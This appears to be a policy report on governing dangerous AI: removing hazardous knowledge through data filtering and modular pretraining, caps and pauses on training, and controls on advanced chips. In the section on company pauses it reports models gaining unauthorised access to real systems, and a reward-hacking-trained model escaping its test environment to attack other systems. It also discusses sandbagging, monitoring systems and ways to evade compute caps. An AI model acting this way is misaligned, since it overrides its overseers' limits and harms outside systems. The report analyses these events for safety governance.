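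Filtering produces a model that lacks the filtered knowledge for every user, so a developer that also wanted a version for vetted virologists would have to pretrain a second model. To avoid this, researchers have tried to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the network that they can delete later. *Gradient Routing* (2024) did this for virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Even after the researchers deleted that part and retrained the model on virology, its prediction error had risen almost six times as much on text related to bioweapons as on general web text.

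Shilov and colleagues refined the method. The developer reserves some of the network's units for the forbidden subject. Training texts labelled as forbidden change only those units. The developer switches the reserved units off for texts labelled as safe, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Texts that may or may not be forbidden can change any part of the network. After training, the developer sets the reserved units to zero.

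The main benefit is that the method tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved units have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes them too, so deleting them also removes much of what the labels missed. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU and between 85 and 92 million after filtering. The method therefore resisted tampering about as well as filtering, but it made training 6% less efficient.

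In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each subject its own module. They used four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language), so a single training run allows 16 combinations of modules. When only half of the training data was labelled, models trained on filtered data did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model that had received 85% of its training. The modular model, with its modules for those subjects deleted, did only as well as an ordinary model that had received 60%. Some of this remaining performance comes from general command of language, which a model would learn from any text.

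Roland and colleagues' test of tamper resistance was mild. Their attacker had about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues say that a better-equipped attacker should be able to recover part of the knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that no production Claude model uses the method and that perhaps none ever will. The method would also not protect against theft of the complete model, since the developer's own copy would contain every module.

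### Narrow models and Evo 2

A developer can also build several specialised models instead of one general-purpose model. In the variant that Roland and colleagues call model branching, the developer pretrains a shared base model on filtered data and then fine-tunes separate copies, each on one sensitive subject. A security company's copy would be fine-tuned on software vulnerabilities but not on virology. Branching costs less than pretraining each model separately, but the developer has to keep several models running, and some may have few users.

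Protein and genome models are much narrower. They learn from biological sequences rather than prose, so they cannot guide a novice through an experiment or write malware. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that these models could help design new pathogens, and that they are usually open-weight and small enough to modify easily.

Evo 2 is the best-known one of them that developers have tried to make safer. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from all forms of life. Its developers left out of the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants. ScienceBlog reports that the model handled such viruses poorly and did no better than chance on some tasks. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological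 AI* reports that the model produced only random DNA when prompted for viruses that infect humans.

The exclusion was less effective once other researchers trained the model further. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* found that further training partly restored some abilities relevant to misuse. On one of them, the model scored 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* concluded that current filtering of genome models may not be particularly effective, since others can sometimes recover the excluded knowledge quickly.

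No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so these tests cannot show how much ability the exclusion removed. Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison with other models, training protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much for other proteins. However, modest further training restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing time even in the largest model. Their tests measured skill with viral proteins in general, and nobody has a reliable way to convert such scores into a risk of harm.

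Other AI systems may help people get around a narrow model's limits. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that general language models can help people remove safeguards from open biological models. It predicts that data filtering will slow or deter adversaries but not block them.

### Restricting the data itself

One developer may exclude dangerous data from training, but others can still use the data if anyone can download them. Some biologists therefore want to restrict access to the data themselves. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls on data that are more useful for causing harm. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of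 AI*, published in *Science* in 2026, calls on governments and research funders to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data, keep almost everything else open, and reassess the restrictions regularly.

Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind these proposals, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". Pannu also said developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a real risk, so some make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

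In the experiments with protein models, removing one group of viruses from the training data mostly affected the model's skill with that group, so controls on a few dangerous families might work without making models worse at the rest of biology. But most of the relevant protein data is already public, and nobody can recall every copy, so restrictions can help most with data that laboratories haven't produced yet. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants tiered access to the very large datasets expected in the coming years. Yassif considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens alone would be enough.

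Restrictions could also slow legitimate work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the proposed access levels would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic, when researchers everywhere needed data on a dangerous new virus. Such a system would need a way to admit thousands of scientists within days, and that emergency route would be easier to abuse than the normal one.

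### What removal cannot reach

A model can use facts that it never learned if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, which is a reason to combine it with filtering. However, no defence they tried withstood supplied documents and fine-tuning together. They add that a model that has to search for dangerous facts may offer limited help, since the user could run the same search. This is less reassuring as AI agents get better at finding scattered papers and working out what follows from them.

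Filtering also works better for facts than for general dispositions and skills. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their result with those of other teams, who found that filtering out toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate. They think this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or obliging without any specific knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

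Programming is an especially awkward case because a model that can find a flaw in a program to repair it can usually find one to exploit it, and it learns this from ordinary code as well as from hacking manuals. Developers could remove some known techniques by leaving out the manuals, but they would have to give up much of what customers pay for to remove the underlying skill. Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can separate abilities that overlap this much.

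Removing dangerous knowledge from a model also makes it less useful to defenders, such as researchers developing vaccines against dangerous viruses. A developer that keeps control of the weights could put this knowledge in a removable module and leave the module in place only for approved users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler option, in which the provider serves everyone the same filtered model but connects it to a database of sensitive documents only for people it trusts. This would work because a filtered model can still use dangerous information from documents it is given, which is a weakness when an attacker supplies them.

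People can also use these tools to remove knowledge for bad reasons. *Position* (2026), a critique of alignment research, argues that keyword filters can easily strip particular facts or historical events from a model, and that newer classifiers make it increasingly feasible to remove viewpoints too. Someone who alters widely used public data could affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. Publishing a list of removed subjects would help outsiders notice such abuse, but a detailed list of removed weapons knowledge would also help attackers work out what to look for.

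### Where nobody can withdraw access

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model matters most when the developer publishes the weights or has them stolen, because the developer can then no longer refuse requests or close accounts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering training data among the strongest defences for open-weight models, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. People can still teach the model that ability, so filtering mostly delays attackers and raises their costs. During that delay, holders of sensitive data and suppliers of synthetic DNA may still be able to refuse an attacker.

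Before pretraining, the developer has to decide what to filter out of the training data. If it later discovers that the filter missed something, the lasting fix is to pretrain again, so it will be strongly tempted to rely on unlearning instead. It should therefore have its own staff or outside evaluators try to restore the removed ability before release, with at least the data and computing power a realistic attacker would have. Otherwise the failure may first appear in a modified copy that a stranger has posted online.

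This kind of test is also useful for closed models, because a model that still fails after intensive training on the subject is more likely to lack the knowledge than to be sandbagging.

Outsiders can rarely check how thoroughly developers have filtered dangerous knowledge out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful data, but none said precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had judged the result. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves the detection of individual harms to future training.

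## Capping or pausing the training of stronger models

Removing virology knowledge from a model does not stop its successor from becoming better at planning, programming and research in general. A limit on training does, because the more capable model is never built. A cap forbids training runs above a stated size, a pause stops some or all of the work for a time, and pacing, a term AI companies adopted in 2026, slows development without stopping it. Each is meant to keep it possible to stop a model before anyone has its weights.

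### A draft treaty for a worldwide cap

Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out what a global cap would involve in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can do so safely, which they say could take decades. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead an international coalition and be the first members of its governing council.

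Under the agreement, developers could freely carry out training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would need the coalition's approval and would have to let it monitor the run. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Scher and colleagues set these thresholds low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and because algorithms will have improved by the time a treaty takes effect.

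These limits are far below the compute used to train current models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would have exceeded the limits. Grok 4 took about 500 times the permitted maximum. The European and American laws described earlier only impose duties on models above this maximum, while the agreement would forbid developers to train them.

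To enforce the limits, the coalition would first have to find the chips. Its members would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence work and challenge inspections of sites that another party finds suspicious. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect gaming computers or most university laboratories, but it would cover every commercial AI data centre.

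Inside a monitored facility, inspectors must determine whether the chips are training a new model or only running an existing one, which the agreement allows. At first they would need continuous physical access. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips so that owners could use them more freely with fewer visits. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists other methods for data centres, including switches that disable chips, limits on the connections between chips, and measurements taken from outside that indicate the type of work. Limits on connections are useful because chips training a large model together must constantly exchange data, much more than chips answering separate users.

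Reinforcement learning makes a limit on training harder to verify. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. Most of the computation can go into generating the attempts, which is inference, rather than into changing the weights. An inspector who saw only power use and network traffic might mistake the training for ordinary service to customers.

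The agreement also restricts research, since better algorithms would let developers build stronger models without exceeding the cap. Governments would prohibit work that advances frontier AI or makes the cap harder to verify, drawing on their experience with nuclear and chemical weapons research. These restrictions seem the weakest part of the scheme because research is harder to detect than a large cluster of chips, which draws power and gives off heat. A researcher can work on a new training method with a notebook and a few chips.

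The coalition would offer hesitant states security and access to AI infrastructure, and might impose economic sanctions on those that stayed out. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined coalition could "sufficiently suppress" dangerous development elsewhere. The main penalty against the United States or China would probably be that the other country resumed training.

The agreement would have no end date. The parties could change the thresholds once it was in force, and Scher and colleagues kept the number of governments needed for a change small so that the parties could act quickly. But if nobody can say what scale of training is dangerous, it is also hard to say when it has become safe to raise the limit.

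### Small sites and better algorithms

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. Sixteen H100s would then perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would take about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would take almost five years.

An unmonitored site could therefore pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks without an inspector noticing. The 16-chip rule does little to enforce that lower threshold, but it makes the forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP impractically slow at any single site, so an evader would have to link several.

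In distributed training, each site works on its own share of the data, and the sites exchange model updates over ordinary networks. The table shows how long training would take if this exchange wasted no computing time. In reality it wastes some, and if it wasted half, every figure would double.

| Linked sites of 16 chips | Total chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
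| 1 | 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 100 | 1,600 | 4 hours | 18 days | 25 years |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 3 minutes | 4 hours | 90 days |

At the 2025 price, the chips for 100 sites would cost about $50 million. A wealthy company or a small state could afford that and break the cap in about a month if nobody noticed that the sites were working together. Matching Grok 4 within a few months would take about $5 billion of chips at 10,000 secret sites, and an operation of that size would be hard to hide from suppliers, electricity companies and its own staff. So distributed training threatens the cap of 10^24 FLOP much more than a ban on runs as large as today's largest.

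Better algorithms threaten both. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a run of 10^22 FLOP will achieve what 10^24 achieves today after about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3), and a run just under the cap will match Grok 4 after 5.7 years (ln 500 / ln 3). At the 27-fold rate calculated earlier for doubled AI progress, these periods shrink to 1.4 and 1.9 years. How long the cap stays useful therefore depends on the research restrictions, which are the part that inspectors can check least well.

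The parties could lower the thresholds every year instead, but then they would soon have to monitor much smaller machines. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers, unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work can be done with very little compute. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that further advances could undermine it.

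Inspectors might find signs that the cap is failing, such as discrepancies in chip inventories or unexplained electricity use. A new model with abilities that no permitted run could have produced would be a worse sign, because its weights would already exist.

### Which tools are ready

Barnett and colleagues graded 35 tools that governments could use to halt or restrict AI development. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means the tool lacks even a working prototype or important parts of it are still undefined. They rated 15 tools high, 12 medium and 8 low, and called the grades preliminary best estimates. The grades don't account for politics. For example, verifiably shutting down a chip factory is rated high because satellites and electricity meters would show the shutdown, even though no government is close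 to agreeing to one.

The last column below updates some of these grades based on events since July 2025. The updates are this report's judgement, not Barnett and colleagues'.

| Tool | Grade in July 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic inspection of data centres | High | High as technology; no international inspectorate has begun work |
| Compute thresholds | High | High; laws in the EU and California use them |
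| Capability thresholds | Medium | Medium; companies use them but struggle to show when a model has crossed one |
| Auditors based inside companies | Medium | Close to high; Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators |
| AI systems that audit AI development | Low | Medium for a company's own use; low for convincing a rival state |
| Models that resist fine-tuning | Low | Between low and medium; data filtering has produced small models that resist for a while |
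| Controls built into chips, for location or use | Low | Low; the draft treaty still leaves them for the coalition to develop |
| Prohibiting and watching algorithmic research | Medium | Medium at best; AI agents now do part of the research |

Automated auditing has changed most. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for its more capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers.

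That system works, but OpenAI built it to monitor its own machines, where it has full access and no reason to deceive itself. An inspector from Beijing or Washington would need to know that the monitor was running on every chip and that nobody had altered it. Controls built into chips are meant to provide that assurance, but they are much less developed.

### Speed limits, sabotage and a statutory ban

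*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes capping both the training of AI systems and the speed at which they run. As Barnett and colleagues summarise it, the plan aims to prevent AI that combines autonomy, generality and greater-than-human intelligence. Hardware in the chips would enforce the limits, and developers would face greater liability for such systems. The speed cap would limit what a company can gain from heavier inference, which a training cap alone would not do. However, the plan depends heavily on the kind of hardware that Barnett and colleagues graded low.

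*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each state threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to produce destabilising AI. This arrangement is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The proposal also includes export controls and better security to keep AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Under this kind of deterrence, hostile states need not trust one another or admit inspectors. But they must still discover a secret project in time, agree roughly on what counts as going too far, and strike without starting a war. Data centres are easy to hit, as the strikes on Amazon's in March 2026 showed, but a state could also easily hit one by mistake or on a pretext. A developer who expected sabotage would also have a strong reason to spread its chips over small hidden sites.

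Barnett and colleagues also propose a moratorium on making new AI chips. Rivals could fairly easily check that it was being followed because the factories are few, expensive and easy to spot, and a state could impose it on others as a last resort. The moratorium would not affect chips already in use.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objects that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. The list of precursors makes this objection serious, because a trait that seems a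 distant warning when legislators draft a bill may be an ordinary product feature by the time they vote. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### What the companies stopped, and what they resumed

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints the letter and defends this restraint because it allowed people who disagree about the size of the danger to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the letter soft-pedalling, complaining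 that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean anything from models escaping a test to the end of humanity.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz quotes a count that puts the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. The letter is good evidence that senior researchers are worried, but weak evidence of what most employees think.

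OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter without committing to stop anything. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Anthropic pointed to its research on recursive self-improvement, published in June, when it became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the same month that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its training.

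Details published in August described a narrower measure than "paused training" suggests. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the new safeguards, and many jobs for its coming model Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems.

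On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models under evaluation had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the response. The company paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and suspended the riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed the tests and most of the reinforcement learning, but some high-risk tasks remained suspended until they could be manually reviewed or a better monitor was available.

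These pauses are evidence that stopping can give a developer time to fix specific problems. In April, before the incidents, Anthropic had frozen changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because it was producing them faster than its staff could check them. Anthropic's review flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for faults such as rewarding cheating. To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

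But each company chose what to suspend, set its own conditions for resuming, and told the public weeks later. The online post *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* quotes Altman as saying that the whole field will have to coordinate, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Pachocki went further, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared standards.

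Companies that agree to slow down may break competition law. An OpenAI employee who signed the July letter raised this problem, and Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI still called on the companies to immediately establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

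### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models but not halt training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models are strong enough for this research, and he believes an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk.

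Amodei (2026) followed with proposals for legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Capability thresholds would hold back developers whose safety and security had not kept up. He also proposes a "speed limit" that would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

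Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the new model can still be used for safety and security research during that time, and that Anthropic presents this and its other measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest to strengthen its safeguards, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with them by then. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it has better detectors of misuse.

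A waiting period delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the older model lets them work 80% as fast as the new one would. A 60-day wait then delays progress by 12 days per generation, and the total delay depends on how many generations follow.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of a waiting period with a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found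 that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The two analyses agree partly because they share a model, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. Both results are well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

Even these figures may overstate the proposal's benefits. Lifland assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement, but Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could improve its model in steps too small to count. It could also label capability research as safety research, since the two often use the same experiments. An evaluator working inside the company might catch this by checking which model each research team had used.

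Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was offering to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure. Lifland, by contrast, calls the experiment non-negligible, partly because companies will learn how to carry out such a wait. He would prefer a longer wait and a cap on the compute companies devote to AI research.

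### The case against a limit

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals will keep training stronger models. Scher and colleagues largely accept this for a country acting alone. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Amodei concludes that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause anyway to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks fail, he wants it to resume as slowly as it safely can.

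Their disagreement depends on what the Chinese government would do, and there is little evidence either way. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that is a much smaller commitment than letting inspectors into data centres. The size of a country's lead does at least indicate how long it could pause by itself without losing that lead. Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. That leaves room for a six-week delay, but not for the many years that Lifland thinks alignment research needs.

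Verification would also be intrusive. Inspectors in data centres could learn commercial and military secrets, and Barnett and colleagues' list of tools includes tracking the location and employers of key researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think there would be more without it. Barnett and colleagues argue that governments which wait until dangerous models are in use will need far more invasive measures. Their argument is persuasive for chips, since counting machines at a few hundred large sites is much less intrusive than searching homes and offices. It is weaker for research, because even an early and narrow ban requires someone to read scientists' work and decide which ideas are allowed.

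Delay can also harm people. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Under the draft treaty people could keep using existing models, including for medical research, but Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up beneficial abilities. They say many experts put the chance of human extinction at about 10%, and argue that even this is far more risk than society tolerates from nuclear power or any other industry. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, or who doubts that researchers would make good use of the time, could reasonably reject a pause of decades. A delay of a few months is easier to defend, because it gives up less and because the repairs of 2026 show what companies can do in that time.

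While training is capped or paused, chips and ideas accumulate. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the compute available for AI will grow tenfold in two years. If governments banned large training runs for those two years but let chip production continue, companies could start again at ten times the old scale, with two years of new ideas to try at once. The resulting jump could be more dangerous than steady progress. Anthropic's six-week delay has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its other research continues, so Lifland's model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A moratorium on chip production would limit the build-up, as would the treaty's restrictions on research. Governments could also raise the cap in small steps and test the models at each one.

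Finally, critics say limits protect the companies already ahead. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. According to Parekh, Anthropic's share price rose about 8% on the day the plan appeared. Investors may therefore not have seen it as a great sacrifice, though a share price can rise for many reasons.

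Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small newcomer would be exempt until it caught up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two other points that fit poorly with the accusation. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says complying with federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to shield itself would normally ask for federal law to override state laws and limit its liability.

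The charge applies more strongly to the draft treaty, whatever the intent behind it. Companies could keep selling models trained with hundreds of times the permitted compute, while a newcomer could never legally train a competing model. Governments could tax the resulting profits or regulate prices, as they do with other monopolies they have created. They would also have to resist lobbying by companies that preferred the cap to competition.

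## Controlling who gets advanced chips and computing power

Governments could not enforce a cap on training without knowing who has the chips. They can also stop particular buyers from getting chips, as the United States has tried to do with China since October 2022.

Chips are easier to control than most other inputs to AI because they are physical objects, they are expensive, and few companies can make them. Inspectors can count chips, and a smuggled chip is missing from its original location, whereas a thief can copy a file of model weights and leave the original in place. In 2025, an Nvidia H100 cost about $31,000, so 10,000 of them cost over $300 million. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea produce advanced chips for other companies, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

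A government that controls these steps can keep people it distrusts from doing large training runs and cut off supplies to a buyer that breaks its conditions. It is much less able to stop someone who needs only a few chips to run a finished model.

### Equipment, factories and licences

The first control point is the machinery for making chips. The United States needs help from the Netherlands and Japan to control it, because important suppliers are based there. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, describes exemptions and incentives for countries that adopt matching rules.

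These controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking less than their designers expected. The US threshold was meant to cover production of chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or finer. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that in September 2023, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone turned out to contain a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Such a failure may become apparent only when a finished product goes on sale, long after the factory has learned to make the chip.

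A Chinese company can also design a chip at home and have it made abroad, perhaps through a front company. Since January 2025, US rules have required factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had allowed three ways to overcome this presumption, all relying on approved or authorised designers or packagers. In November 2026 it restricted their use according to where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

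The main tool for controlling finished chips is the export licence. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to US customers, and buyers must screen their remote users. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, remains restricted.

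A licensing rule has to define which chips it covers, and sellers then design chips that fall outside the definition. The 2022 rules relied heavily on how fast chips exchange data. CSIS notes that manufacturers could understate this speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. Officials also underestimated how far a developer could get by combining many weaker chips, which works despite being inefficient.

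### Resale and the Megaspeed case

A licence binds the first buyer most tightly, but chips are often resold. Nvidia sells to computer manufacturers, which build the chips into systems for data centres and cloud providers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed diversion was happening further down this chain. He said of the final users that "obviously they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

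The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, prompted the hearing. US authorities have been investigating whether it supplied American computing power to Chinese customers, and lawmakers want to know whether it also sent chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) sets out the chronology, relying largely on reporting by The New York Times.

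In October 2023, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to block sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, transferred Megaspeed to a newly formed Singapore company. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended the year with $33 million in assets, including $5.7 million in cash. The full $33 million would have bought about 1,000 H100s. Megaspeed then secured a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips, enough for about 32,000 H100s per billion.

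No licensing officer had to approve these sales, because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. An officer with the file would have seen several warning signs:

- the change of ownership just after the rules tightened
- a new parent company with no history
- orders far larger than the buyer's own means
- no record in the business
- a main customer headquartered in China

None of these signs proves diversion, since a legitimate new cloud company may also depend on borrowed money and one large client. But together they would have justified asking who ultimately controlled Megaspeed and who would use the chips, and refusing a licence until someone answered.

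Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies. One possible source was Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. US rules do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States, so suppliers could sell to Aivres without one.

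The government also left gaps in its controls. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system written in the last days of the Biden administration. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this made it possible to ship chips to Chinese companies' operations outside China until the Commerce Department issued guidance about a year later. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that the department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export-control bureau. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

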